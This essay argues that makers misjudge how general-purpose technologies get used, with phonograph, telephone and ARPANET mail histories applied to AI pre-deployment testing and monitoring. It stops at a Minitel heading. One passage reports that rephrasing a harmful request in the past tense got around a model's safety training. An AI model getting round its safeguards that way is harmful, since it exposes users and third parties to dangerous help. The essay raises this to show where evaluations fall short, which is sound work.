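# Why makers misjudge how general-purpose technologies get used, and what this means for AI evaluations

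## What does it mean to misjudge how a technology will be used?

A general-purpose technology can serve many unrelated purposes, most of which its users choose. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. The makers of such a technology (the people or firms that design it) have to decide what to build, test and advertise before they know how customers will use it. In the usual accounts, the phonograph, the telephone, computer networks and text messaging all came to be used mainly for purposes their makers had ranked low, overlooked or discouraged. The documentary evidence for this is stronger in some cases than in others.

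Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position, except that they test each new model before release and rely partly on those tests to decide whether to release it. Can a developer anticipate the uses that become substantial only after release? If not, how should it watch for them?

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics, where it has a stricter meaning. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey use it for a technology, or a closely related group of technologies, that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving in efficiency and range, and that makes many further inventions possible. It must also have no close substitutes, which excludes the felt-tipped pen, an example a critic playfully proposed. A technology with one generic function,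 such as the three-masted sailing ship, can qualify if the whole economy depends on it.

For the study of misjudged use, a technology can be called general-purpose in a loose sense if its users choose what it is for. The phonograph qualifies because its users decide which sounds to record, though hardly anyone would say it affected the economy as much as electricity did. The historical cases therefore differ in how general they are, and a lesson from the phonograph may not apply to a technology with as many uses as the computer.

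Bekar and colleagues add that these technologies usually start out crude, with few uses. The electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but they see no sharp point at which it changed. They name computers and the Internet as technologies whose generality came as a surprise, whereas biotechnology and nanotechnology showed their potential early. But seeing that a technology will have many uses is much easier than saying what they will be. Someone could have correctly predicted that biotechnology would have many uses without naming any of its eventual products.

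AI developers are in that position now. *AI and the Economy* (2026) applies a three-part version of the economists' test for general-purpose technologies (use across industries, continuous improvement, strong links to other innovations) and finds that AI meets all three criteria. Developers sell their models as general from the start, so they can expect to be surprised by how people use them, but they don't know what the surprises will be.

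Deployers and users also have their own views of how a technology is used. A deployer is whoever puts the technology into users' hands, which may be the maker or another firm. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Klarna, a payments company that built a customer assistant on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the maker of that technology and Klarna is the deployer. For ChatGPT, its own chat product, OpenAI is both. The maker knows the most about the model, the deployer knows the most about the setting, and only the user knows the purpose. Each may have a different idea of the intended use. From here on, "intended use" means the use that the maker designed, tested and marketed the technology for.

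The distance between maker and user is new for much of the AI industry. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) contrast general-purpose models with older systems built for one job, such as scoring applicants for credit. The developer of a credit-scoring system often worked alongside the customer and knew what the system was for. General-purpose models go to firms that adapt them, build them into products and sell those products to others, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues consider many of the final uses hard or even impossible to foresee. They point out that the law has long allowed for this by not holding telephone makers responsible for crimes that people organise by phone.

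### Omission, misranking and rejection

A usage forecast is a prediction, made before release, of what people will use a technology for and how much. It lists the uses and gives each a weight. Together, the weights are a guess at the usage distribution, which is the share of all activity that goes to each kind of use. A maker can list the wrong uses, give them the wrong weights, or exclude a use it clearly recognized.

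Take an invented product, a small clip-on camera that a firm sells to cyclists for filming accidents.

- Omission: nobody at the firm ever thinks of birdwatchers, who fix the camera inside nest boxes and within two years are buying most of the stock.
- Misranking: the firm's plan lists holiday filming as a minor extra worth 2% of recordings, and it turns out to be half of them.
- Rejection: the firm learns in trials that delivery riders film their arguments with customers, decides that this is an abuse of a safety device and blocks it, although riders want the camera for little else.

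People who tell these stories afterwards tend to describe all three errors as "they never saw it coming", which is true only of the birdwatchers. The difference matters because the remedies have little in common. A maker can address omission by searching more widely before release, or by watching for unlisted uses afterwards. Misranking calls for better numbers, perhaps from a larger trial. More research would not have helped with the delivery riders, because the firm already had the information, but its own view of what the camera was for kept it from using it.

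The errors also leave different evidence for historians. A misranked use appears in a plan with a low ranking, and a rejected use often appears in a memo or a rule against it. The evidence for an omission is only that the records don't mention the use, which is weaker because people don't write down everything they consider.

Whether a use counts as misranked or omitted depends partly on how specific the maker's list of uses is. If the camera firm's plan had included "filming things outdoors", the nest-box use would count as misranked rather than omitted, and a sufficiently vague plan would make any firm look far-sighted. A workable rule is to treat a use as listed only if a reader of the plan could have designed a feature or a test for it.

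A maker can forbid a use without misjudging whether it will happen. If a camera firm bans filming in changing rooms but expects some buyers to try it anyway, its forecast is sound. The firm makes a forecasting error when it plans as if a use won't happen because it disapproves of that use. Whether the disapproval is justified is a separate moral or commercial question.

Any of these errors can leave a maker facing an emergent use, a use that the maker had not planned for and that becomes substantial after release.

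### Dominant by which measure?

When people say a technology "turned out to be for" something, they are making a claim about its dominant use, the use with the largest share of actual activity. That claim is incomplete without a measure of activity. Suppose a phone app answers typed questions and has 1,000 users, each of whom uses it for only one thing. The figures for one month are as follows.

| Use | Users | Hours | Revenue |
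|---|---|---|---|
| Finding recipes | 800 (80%) | 400 (20%) | $400 (10%) |
| Practising a language | 150 (15%) | 1,500 (75%) | $600 (15%) |
| Drafting contracts | 50 (5%) | 100 (5%) | $3,000 (75%) |

Whether a founder misjudged how a product would be used can depend on how use is measured. Suppose a chatbot has more users for recipes than for anything else, but people spend the most time on language practice, and contract work brings in the most revenue. A founder who had predicted a legal tool could claim to be right based on revenue, while a journalist who interviewed users at random would call the founder badly wrong. Counting messages would give another ranking if language learners type in short bursts and lawyers paste in whole documents.

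Shares can also mislead about growth. If the app grows tenfold while contracts slip from 5% of users to 3%, the number of people drafting contracts still rises from 50 to 300, and that increase should matter to anyone worried about faulty contracts. None of these measures tracks harm, either. A bad contract can make someone lose their house, which is far worse than a dinner spoiled by a bad recipe, so the use with the fewest users may well be the one that most needs testing.

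### Why a test contains a guess about use

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues describe a language model as first learning to fill in missing words across a vast body of text. To do this well, it builds an internal representation of language that it can then use for many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, but there is no agreed boundary for the term. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power, and treats the boundary as shifting with a model's tools, permissions and surroundings.

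Those surroundings are the reason to distinguish a model from a system, which is the model plus everything that makes it usable. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system that adds a chat window, web access and filters. Letting a model send email gives it new uses without any retraining.

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test that informs the decision whether to release a model. Such tests have changed decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

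For a system with one job, it is obvious what to test. The developer of a credit-scoring model holds back some past applications whose outcomes are known, runs the model on them and counts the errors. Wang and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model has no such target, so evaluators write scenarios that each represent a use they would like the model to serve. Choosing these scenarios means forecasting how the model will be used, even if no one states the forecast. Raman and colleagues likewise list reliance on assumptions about user behaviour among the main limits of testing before release.

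Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) describes a method that Musa and two colleagues had introduced in 1987. Before testing a program, engineers write an operational profile, which specifies how people will use it, so that the tests resemble real use and give meaningful reliability figures. The profile makes the engineers' guess about use explicit, but the guess can still be wrong. In *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), engineers used such a profile to drive the testing of a large industrial system. The reliability they then measured in a trial release differed from what they had expected, which they attributed to a mismatch between the profile and how people used the system in the trial.

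The arithmetic behind this is short. If a share *p* of requests goes to each use, and the system fails on a fraction *f* of the requests of that kind, then

overall failure rate = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ

A test can measure the *f* terms, but the *p* terms come from a forecast. Suppose the question app fails on 1% of recipe requests, 2% of language requests and 20% of contract requests. Before launch, its maker expects 90% recipes and 10% language practice, and so predicts a failure rate of 1.1%. After launch, the requests turn out to be 80% recipes, 15% language practice and 5% contracts, which makes the true rate 2.1%. The prediction was too low by almost half even though every measurement in the test was accurate, and nearly half of all the failures occur on contract requests, which the test didn't cover.

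Omitting a use does more damage here than misranking it. If the maker had listed contracts but given them a weight of 1%, the prediction would have been about 1.3%, which is also too low. But the maker would have had the 20% figure and could have corrected the total once the real shares came in. A maker who left contracts off the list would have no figure to reweight. A maker who had considered contracts and rejected them as a use would probably have tested whether the app declines to write them, and would know nothing about the quality of those it wrote anyway.

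Some tests don't require knowing what share of use each task makes up. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance, and if the worry is a biological weapon, one success matters more than any average. But evaluators still have to guess about use when they choose which dangers to test for and which tools to give the model. They also have to guess how people will word their requests. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training, so a test can include the right topic and still miss how people will ask about it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification*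 (2026) argues that many of the effects of AI come from the ways people adapt to it, misuse it or rely on it too heavily, and that current evaluation methods largely overlook them.

Post-deployment monitoring is the ongoing study of how people use a released system and with what effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information used in monitoring into data on how other products integrate and use a model, data on what happens inside each application, and reports of incidents and wider impacts. It describes current practice as inconsistent and rarely standardised, with unresolved privacy concerns. Some of these sources can also reveal problems earlier than others. With the question app, checking the requests would have shown contracts arriving in the first month, whereas an incident report would have come only after a contract failed and somebody traced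 the fault to the app.

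## What did the makers of the phonograph and the telephone expect?

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. It recorded a voice as a line of dents in a sheet of tinfoil, and a point running back over the dents reproduced the sound. The following spring, he forecast its uses in *The Phonograph and its Future* (1878), an article in the North American Review. He covered only the uses he considered actual or probable and left the merely possible ones to the newspapers, which had been speculating freely. He admitted to a "somewhat chaotic condition of mind" about where the probable uses ended. He thought nobody could determine the limits of such an invention so early, because something minor might extend them the next day.

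His list ran roughly in this order:

| Use | What Edison described |
|---|---|
| Letters and other dictation | A merchant speaks a letter onto foil and posts it; witnesses in court speak into the machine |
| Books | A professional reader records a book for blind people, or for anyone whose hands and eyes are busy |
| Teaching | A child replays a spelling lesson |
| Music | A friend sings during a morning call, and the household plays the song to guests that evening |
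| Family record | Relatives keep the last words of the dying |
| Copied recordings | Books on metal plates, musical boxes, talking dolls, speaking clocks, advertisements, speeches by statesmen |
| Recorded telephone calls | A phonograph on the line keeps the full text of a business discussion |

Edison explicitly ranked only one of the uses he listed. He called letter-writing and other dictation the "main utility" of the phonograph, and he was designing the standard machine for it. The order he listed the others in is weak evidence of how he rated music against, say, teaching.

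Edison gave letters priority over music, and nothing he wrote about music is as detailed as his plans for letters. He planned a flat plate turned by clockwork, with a spiral groove fine enough to fit about 40,000 words on a ten-inch sheet. He worried that fewer grooves to the inch would suit letters better, but he wanted a single class of machine throughout the world, and long messages would be cheaper to post on one sheet than on two. He also worked out how a clerk would write out a letter from the recording, a few words at a time, if a correspondent in Hong Kong didn't yet own a phonograph.

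Still, Edison wrote that the phonograph would "undoubtedly be liberally devoted to music". Most of his examples are domestic, such as a friend singing or a lullaby for a child, but under musical boxes he came close to describing the record industry. He imagined a cabinet that would reproduce the voice of Adelina Patti, a celebrated soprano, and he thought the invention had already made it possible to sell recorded sounds in unlimited copies. A reader of the article could have designed a feature or a test for recorded music, so by that standard music was on his list. The nearest thing to an omission is the setting in which the music business began, a public room where strangers paid a coin to hear one song.

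### A test that fitted dictation

Edison's main evidence that the phonograph worked was a listening test. Someone read one or more newspaper columns into the machine while Edison's assistants were absent. The assistants, who did not know the article, then listened to the recording and made out every word.

This was a good test of the phonograph for dictation. Listeners who don't know a text can't fill gaps from memory, and a newspaper column contains enough unusual words and names to reveal whether a machine blurs consonants. The test's weakness was probably that the listeners were Edison's assistants, who worked with phonographs, whereas a merchant's clerk would have been new to the sound.

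The only loss that Edison noticed was in the quality of the voice, which he called "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". He even thought that the machine improved the articulation of people who spoke badly. But a few pages later, when he turned to Patti, he called quality the "only element not absolutely assured". So he knew that music needed better sound quality than dictation did and that the machine couldn't yet provide it, though he expected that it soon would. His article describes no test for music like the newspaper test. It contains only his assurance that the phonograph reproduced songs with marvellous accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with his doubts about Patti. If he had tried to calculate a failure rate across all the machine's uses, he would have had a reliable measurement for dictation and almost nothing for music.

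Edison judged durability by the same standard. A foil recording would survive 50 to 100 playings, which he considered enough for all practical purposes. That is plenty for a letter, which the recipient might play twice and file.

### From the office to the saloon

By the end of the 1880s the phonograph recorded on wax cylinders, and the North American Phonograph Company controlled the Edison patents. It divided the country among 33 local companies, which rented machines to offices. Bill Pratt writes in *The Development Of Cylinder Records* that only 19 of the companies were left by 1891, and that none of those had made a profit from office machines.

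Louis Glass, who managed the Pacific Phonograph Company in San Francisco, had meanwhile found another use for the phonograph. In November 1889 he installed a coin-operated machine in the city's Palais Royale. It played a musical cylinder through four listening tubes, each with its own coin slot, so one playing could earn 20 cents. That same year Edison's factory began making musical cylinders for such machines. The Columbia Phonograph Company, which held the territory around Washington, was near John Philip Sousa's United States Marine Band and sold cylinders of Sousa's marches to the other local companies.

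*The Automatic Phonograph in St. Louis*, a June 1891 report in the industry's own journal, The Phonogram, is the best description of the new trade. J. C. Wood, who managed the company for Missouri, had put between 50 and 100 machines in large saloons and restaurants. One on Broadway cleared $100 a week. Two men visited 50 machines twice a day and changed the tunes daily, unless a saloon keeper asked to keep one. To Wood's surprise, the drinkers liked hymns best, and "Nearer, My God, to Thee" earned more than anything else.

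Edison's view of what counted as durable depended heavily on how he expected the phonograph to be used. A hundred dollars is 2,000 nickels, or nearly 300 a day. Even if four people had listened to every playing, a foil record good for 100 playings would have worn out in a day and a half. The wax cylinders in St. Louis lasted for about 5,500 playings.

By then, music had overtaken dictation in earnings, but probably not in number of machines. The local companies held their first convention in Chicago on 28 and 29 May 1890, according to the title page of the *Proceedings of first annual convention of Local Phonograph Companies* (1890). Pratt writes that at the 1891 convention the companies discovered that as many as a third of all machines in operation were used purely for entertainment. He does not cite the proceedings for this figure, so it deserves some caution. The other two-thirds did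 at least some other work, so offices probably still had more machines. But the office machines were making no profit, while the coin machines were bringing in more than some people in the industry thought was good for it.

One of those people warned the local companies in *An Important Suggestion*, published in The Phonogram in January 1891. The writer feared that managers were giving the coin machines too much attention "at the expense of the more legitimate business" of placing phonographs with businessmen. People who saw the phonograph only in saloons, the writer argued, would take it for a toy and never appreciate its value in an office. The writer conceded that the coin trade brought in large immediate revenue, and gave the warning because that revenue made the trade so popular with the companies. The writer proposed that each company hand its coin machines to a separate department,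 leaving the manager free for the important work, and predicted that companies that relied on coin revenue alone would find too late that they had made a fatal mistake.

The parent company was not following this advice very strictly. The same page of the journal describes a music factory that it ran in Jersey City, where a band played into a row of horns and each horn fed a separate phonograph. Workers then replaced the full cylinders with blank ones and the band struck up again. The factory turned out thousands of recordings a month, which sold for one or two dollars each at a fair profit. (Edison had expected copying from a master record to be an easy problem. On this description, a performance yielded only as many cylinders as there were machines in the room.)

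The writer of the warning was right about the coin trade, which boomed for only a few years. The novelty wore off, the supply of new recordings was too small, and by the first decade of the twentieth century arcades could no longer support the industry. But dictation didn't take their place. In the summer of 1891 Columbia had started offering its machines to anyone, for sale as well as for rent, and within a year the other companies were doing the same. Some customers were already listening at home. The report from St. Louis mentions the president of a railway-car company who kept a phonograph in his house just for entertainment, and a banker who had used one for several years for both business and pleasure.

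Edison therefore misranked the phonograph's uses in 1878. He listed music and described fairly well how people would buy it, but put it below dictation. The 1891 warning is a case of rejection. Its writer understood the revenue figures but still regarded amusement as a threat to the machine's real purpose, and would have learned nothing new from better market research. Such research might have helped Edison a little in 1878, though he would have had to ask people about a machine that hardly any of them had heard.

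### A telephone for business and housekeeping

Edison's article also discusses the telephone, which was then two years old. He wrote that because a call left no record, people could use the telephone only for "simple conversational chit-chat" and for business too minor to write down. He proposed attaching a phonograph to the line. People would then choose the telephone for important agreements, and some would find it worthwhile to move half a mile apart to negotiate by wire. Edison probably used "chit-chat" to mean any casual talk, including talk about business. But he had already noticed that people chatted on the telephone, and he considered this a limitation of the device.

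The companies that ran the American telephone system held a similar view for decades. Most of what historians know about this comes from Claude Fischer, a Berkeley sociologist who studied the industry's advertising. In *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, Fischer (1990) found that the industry's promoters saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it in the same way. He credits customers alone with making it a sociable instrument, despite resistance from the industry and its salesmen. Another of his papers, *Gender and the Residential Telephone* (abstract reproduced in moazedi, 2020), reports that companies sold the telephone primarily for business and secondarily for housework, and that women used it for their own social and personal ends.

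The advertisements presented the telephone as a way to send news, order groceries and deal with emergencies, according to a summary of Fischer's work by Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. Advertisements are good evidence of what a company hoped to sell, but not of what customers did. A firm might leave out chatting simply because people needed no encouragement to chat.

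The companies also actively discouraged social calls. In *Smooth Operator*, a WNYC Studios radio interview, Fischer described how they used notices in telephone directories to tell subscribers to keep their calls practical and short. He thinks this remained the message for about the first half-century of the telephone. The notices are stronger evidence than the advertisements, because a company has no reason to print a warning against something nobody does. Fischer also says the companies always knew that their customers liked to call friends and gossip.

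Michèle Martin, another historian of the telephone, told Smithsonian Magazine that women were at first forbidden to use it because business was supposed to have priority. If any company made such a rule, it can't have lasted long where telephones were sold as a help with housework.

Telephone companies had a practical reason to dislike chat on local calls. Many local subscribers paid a flat rate, so a long conversation occupied a line without bringing in more money. Companies charged for each toll call, and *When Telephone Operators were Accountants* describes how operators kept the records for the bills. Gossip could therefore bring in money when it was long-distance. One of the earlier sentimental slogans, "Your voice is you!", which Engines of Our Ingenuity dates to the 1920s, fits this pattern because it was aimed at long-distance customers.

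### What the people who listened in heard

Social calls were easy to observe long before the telephone companies welcomed them. In *Widening Applications of the Telephone*, William Maver (1907) reported that the telephone had changed social life most in the farming communities of the western states. He thought it had virtually removed the isolation of farm life, and described neighbours arranging concerts over the line. His article appeared in Cassier's Magazine midway through the period when directories were telling people to be brief.

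The Saturday Evening Post's *What The Operators Overheard in 1907* reprints a livelier account by an anonymous operator of the same year. She eavesdropped freely and could tell the hour from the kind of call. At eight in the morning, women ordered meat from the butcher. At nine, businessmen bullied her for their numbers. At ten, she heard "interminable conversation between women" about clothes on the flat-rate telephones, which lasted as long as three-quarters of an hour. She noted that she couldn't cut these callers off because her company had no five-minute limit, which suggests that other companies did. At five, wives rang offices to ask whether their husbands were coming home, and from six, young people joked and made plans.

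She was writing to amuse, and she may have remembered the long calls about clothes because they annoyed her. Yet the day she describes includes both the uses the companies advertised and the one they discouraged, all on one household telephone between breakfast and supper.

Fischer reports that two years later a telephone manager in Seattle took a more systematic approach and had calls monitored to find out what people were using the telephone for. Smithsonian Magazine gives the result that historians usually quote: 30% of all calls were "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average. The manager wanted less of such talk.

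If the 7.5 minutes applies only to gossip, as the magazine reports, then gossip may have taken up more time on the system than any other use. Suppose the other 70% of calls averaged three minutes. For every 100 calls, gossip would take 225 minutes and everything else combined would take 210. That would have alarmed a manager who had to provide enough lines and operators, though it could also have helped him decide what to sell. The 30% figure is uncertain because it depends on one man's judgment of which calls were idle. He might have counted a call to arrange a family visit as gossip when the caller saw it as household business. The survey also covered only one city. Even so, it shows that by 1909 at least one manager had measured the social use of the telephone and treated it as a problem to correct.

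The transatlantic telephone service, which opened in 1927, offers the clearest comparison of a forecast with actual use. Time reported that its founders expected most of their income to come from businessmen in a hurry. Frank Jewett, a vice president of the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T), then revealed that 43% of calls were social or frivolous, 28% were miscellaneous "human interest" calls, 25% were between bankers and brokers, and 1% were by journalists. The service was expensive and had a small number of wealthy users, so these figures can't be applied to the ordinary telephone. But this setting should have favoured business calls most, because every minute cost so much, and social calls still outnumbered those between bankers and brokers.

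### How the industry changed its mind

In June 1928 Arthur Page, who ran AT&T's publicity, spoke at a private conference of managers from the Bell System, the group of companies that AT&T controlled. His speech, *Public Relations and Sales* (Page, 1928), ridiculed the old "point of view about not using the telephone for frivolous conversation". He said it made as much commercial sense as car makers asking their customers to drive only on serious errands. Fischer was almost certainly referring to this speech when he told WNYC that one of AT&T's new leaders had admitted the company was wrong to suppress social talk, though in Fischer's version the car makers tell people not to drive on Sundays.

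Page was asking for a new policy, so he had an interest in making his predecessors look foolish. But he was talking to colleagues who knew the old policy and could have contradicted him. He thought the Bell System had served offices very well and homes very inadequately, and he partly blamed its own salesmanship. Soon after he joined the company, he had come across an article written for its house journal that boasted of how little American families spent on telephones. He observed that no other business would try to prove such a thing with statistics. He believed that a monopoly tends to give people "what it thinks they ought to have".

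Page mostly proposed to sell equipment, however. He wanted people to have a telephone beside a comfortable chair so they needn't run to the pantry to answer it, and he spoke with satisfaction of a friend who let a salesman visit and ended up with about six telephones. Of a national advertising programme of about $1 million that year, the company had spent $96,000 on "comfort and convenience" advertisements in women's magazines and $328,000 on long-distance advertising. Page gave frivolous conversation a few sentences in a long speech. The speech therefore documents two separate misjudgements, an undersold market in the home and a disapproval of chat, and Page put far more effort into correcting the first.

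Accounts differ by some years on when the industry started to promote the telephone for socializing. Euronews (2018) dates the change to the 1920s, when new leaders saw that personal calls could be profitable and advertisements began to suggest calling for family news, holiday greetings or just a chat. Other historians stress the Depression, when many households gave up their telephones and Bell needed new reasons for them to subscribe. Both accounts could be right if the change began in the 1920s and the Depression strengthened it. The slogan "Reach out and touch someone" doesn't help date the change. Engines of Our Ingenuity places it in the 1930s, but *AT&T Wireless dumps mLife for updated 'reach out' campaign* (RCR Wireless News) reports that AT&T launched the campaign in 1979.

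Historians also disagree about how far customers, rather than companies, determined how the telephone was used. *America Calling*, Fischer's book on the telephone before 1940, presents users as ultimately deciding what a technology is for. JITE's *Book Review* accepts that theme but questions some of the sampling behind the book's statistics. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a paper on the years from 1880 to 1920, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same campaigns. It concedes that many people ignored the companies' rules but argues that advertising, printed instructions and corrections from operators largely worked. By the 1920s Americans answered promptly, followed a script when they spoke and used the telephone efficiently.

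Both can be right, because the companies taught people how to make a call but failed to control what they talked about. A woman who answered at the first ring and gave her name correctly could still talk for 45 minutes about clothes. The training's success counts against Fischer's claim that consumers alone made the telephone what it became. It also shows that the companies had power over their customers' habits, which makes their failure to stop the gossip more significant.

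The telephone industry rejected social calls, and its rejection lasted much longer than the one in the phonograph trade. The phonograph companies began selling phonographs to the general public about three years after the first coin machine. The telephone companies had a measurement of social calling by 1909, but Page was still arguing against their old attitude in 1928. Their mistake about household use in general was closer to a misranking, since they had always listed it as a use but put it second to business.

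It is harder to show that social calls were the main use of the telephone in these years. They made up less than half of calls both in the Seattle survey (30%) and on the transatlantic line (43%). They may have taken up most of the time on the line in Seattle, if the other calls were short. But they may not have brought in most of the revenue where local subscribers paid a flat rate, because long calls there earned the company no more than short ones.

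## Were computer networks and text messaging foreseen any better?

The engineers who planned ARPANET in the 1960s, France's Minitel around 1980 and text messaging in the mid-1980s foresaw how people would use their systems somewhat better than the telephone's first promoters had. Those promoters had little but the telegraph to reason from, while the later engineers knew the telephone and knew that people like to chat on it. Even so, messages between ordinary users grew far beyond the role the planners had given them.

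### ARPANET, a network for sharing computers

ARPANET, a forerunner of the Internet, was a network of research computers that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started in 1969. Computers were expensive, and a program written for one model usually wouldn't run on another, so research centres kept rewriting software that others already had. ARPA estimated that this duplication more than doubled what the country spent on creating and maintaining software, according to *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), which Bolt Beranek and Newman, the network's main contractor, wrote for the agency. The remedy was "resource sharing", which would let a researcher at one site use a program at another as if it were on the local machine.

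Lawrence Roberts, who ran the project, expected computers to exchange software and work on problems together. In *Early Surprises*, from History of Computer Communications, he recalls that most people instead shared resources in a simpler way, by connecting a terminal to a distant computer and working on it as usual.

Mail between computers began in the autumn of 1971. *Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022) describes how Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, adapted a program that left messages for other users of the same computer by combining it with one that copied files across the network. He used the @ sign to separate the person's name from the computer's. Mail was spreading across the network by early 1972.

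The contractor's history calls the popularity of mail the "largest single surprise" of the programme. It also explains, with hindsight, why mail was so attractive. Letters took days, busy people were seldom free to take a call, and reaching ten people quickly by telephone was nearly impossible. A message could go to all ten at once, at any hour, and they could read it when they chose.

### Did anyone plan for mail?

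In the most dramatic version of the story, nobody foresaw network mail. *The Evolution of ARPANET email* (Hardy, 1996), a student thesis, calls it "completely unanticipated" and argues that the planners never considered it a viable use. *Talking Headers* (Hafner and Lyon, 1996) likewise says that the network's inventors intended it only for resource sharing.

The documents from the time don't support this. Users of a shared computer at MIT had been sending each other mail since 1965, and Roberts came from an MIT laboratory. He published the first plan for ARPANET in October 1967. *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* (Roberts, 1995) lists a message service second among the plan's five reasons for building a network, after balancing load between computers and before sharing data, sharing programs and logging in remotely.

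That list makes Roberts look more far-sighted than he was. *Internet-history Digest, Vol 45, Issue 38*, from a mailing list on the Internet's history, quotes his 1967 paper. Roberts wrote there that a network could carry messages between people, but that this was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". He also observed that earlier attempts at networks had usually aimed at either load sharing or messages. When he listed the reasons again years later, he included mail but left out the remark about its importance.

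Others connected with ARPA ranked communication higher. In April 1968 J.C.R. Licklider, who had directed the agency's computing office, and Bob Taylor, who was then at ARPA, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*, a paper on how computers could help people communicate. Roberts seems to have changed his mind by December 1969. In an account written years later, Bolt Beranek and Newman report that programmers showed him their first protocol, the rules by which the computers would exchange data. It could connect a terminal to a distant program but couldn't carry mail, and Roberts told them to "go back and get it right". If this account is accurate, Roberts was insisting on mail almost two years before Tomlinson's program.

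History of Computer Communications states that mail never appeared in the original specifications. Roberts could still have demanded a protocol general enough for mail without anyone specifying a mail program.

ARPANET mail is therefore a case of misranking. A reader could have designed a mailbox from the 1967 plan, and in 1969 Roberts used mail to test a protocol. The surprise the contractor describes was at how popular mail became. At most, omission describes the programmers whose first protocol did not provide for mail.

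### The missing study behind the 75% figure

Many accounts also say that email made up 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973. The historian Thomas Haigh wanted to use this figure in a history of computing but couldn't find its source, so he asked other historians on a mailing list (Haigh 2020, *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?*).

The claim that mail made up about three-quarters of the network's traffic traces back to Stephen Lukasik, who directed ARPA from 1971 to 1975. In a 2011 article, quoted by one of Haigh's correspondents, he attributed the finding to a 1974 study by MITRE, a research organisation. Gizmodo's *In the 1970s, Email Was Special* draws on a 2015 interview in which he described commissioning the study, and gives the result as roughly 75% of all packets, the small blocks into which the network divided its data. Hafner and Lyon date the study to 1973. They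 also interviewed Lukasik, so all three accounts probably rely on his memory.

Nobody in Haigh's discussion had seen the study. The same correspondent thought it odd that Licklider and a colleague had written at length about mail in a 1978 survey of network uses without mentioning such a striking number. Haigh also worried that a historian might copy the figure from Wikipedia, which gave no real source for it, and that Wikipedia could then cite the historian as its source.

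Other people who worked on the network remember the traffic differently:

- Haigh heard indirectly from Dave Crocker, Vint Cerf and Dan Lynch, three network pioneers. They thought mail was a majority of the bytes by the end of 1973, though possibly not of the packets. None of them recalled a study.
- Robert Kahn, who helped design the network, told History of Computer Communications that mail probably led by the number of things people did, while some other activities probably transmitted more bits.
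- Crocker (2004), in *questions on arpanet*, had earlier said that the reports he remembered from the 1970s and 1980s had Telnet, the system for remote login, dominating the traffic.

Crocker therefore appears on both sides, and Kahn contradicts the other three about bytes. Some of the disagreement may come from what each person was counting. ARPANET packets held up to 128 bytes, so a finished message of 1,000 characters would fit into eight of them. Someone logged in to a distant computer through Telnet could send a separate packet for every keystroke. Typing the same 1,000 characters would then take 1,000 packets, and the distant computer might send as many back to display them. The claim is therefore hardest to believe as 75% of packets and more plausible as a majority of bytes.

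Telnet and mail also overlapped. Someone without a computer on site could log in to a distant one and read mail there, which would have counted as Telnet if classified by program but as mail if classified by purpose. The traffic statistics that the network's operators published don't settle the matter, because they didn't separate mail from other uses.

Mail was clearly a large use of ARPANET by 1973 or 1974, and may well have been the dominant one by number of actions, though its share of traffic is unknown. The network was also useful for sharing computers. Roberts surveyed its users in 1973 and calculated that their computing would have cost three times as much without it. He headed the project and had reason to find a large saving, but some of the users he describes had no computer of their own.

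Early in 1973, traffic was growing tenfold every ten months, and Roberts wrongly predicted that the network would run out of capacity in nine months. Growth then slowed to a doubling every twenty months. Bolt Beranek and Newman suggest that the popular computers on the network had filled up with remote users before the network reached capacity. If so, Hafner and Lyon are wrong to say that people used very little of the network's capacity for resource sharing.

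### A complaint from the auditors

ARPA's managers were among the heaviest users of mail, so they didn't need a study to discover it. Hafner and Lyon describe Lukasik travelling with a 30-pound "portable" terminal and checking his messages every hour during meetings. His office directors soon noticed that mail was the quickest way to get his approval. When he complained that his messages were a mess, Roberts wrote him a program overnight that listed them and let him file or delete them. Other programmers improved on it. *The Computer as a Communication Device* (2019), a history named after the 1968 paper, explains that the most popular successor, by John Vittal, let a reader answer a message without retyping the address.

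For a long time ARPA let its contractors use the network for free, which helped. Bolt Beranek and Newman thought this had let people experiment without having to justify each use by its costs and benefits. If laboratories had paid for each message, the people working there might have taken longer to discover that they liked mail.

Lukasik told Gizmodo's *The Defense Department Got Mad at DARPA* that defence auditors "slapped our wrist" for building a communication system, which was the Defense Communications Agency's job. This too rests on Lukasik's memory. ARPA handed the network over to that agency in July 1975, but the complaint may not have been the reason. ARPA had always meant to pass the network to an outside operator once it worked, and the contractor's history doesn't mention the auditors. Gizmodo links the complaint to the later decision to create a separate military network.

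The auditors understood what ARPANET had become, but objected because the rules assigned that kind of system to someone else. Mail gave ARPA a faster way to run itself, though it earned the agency no money.

### Minitel and the help channel in Strasbourg

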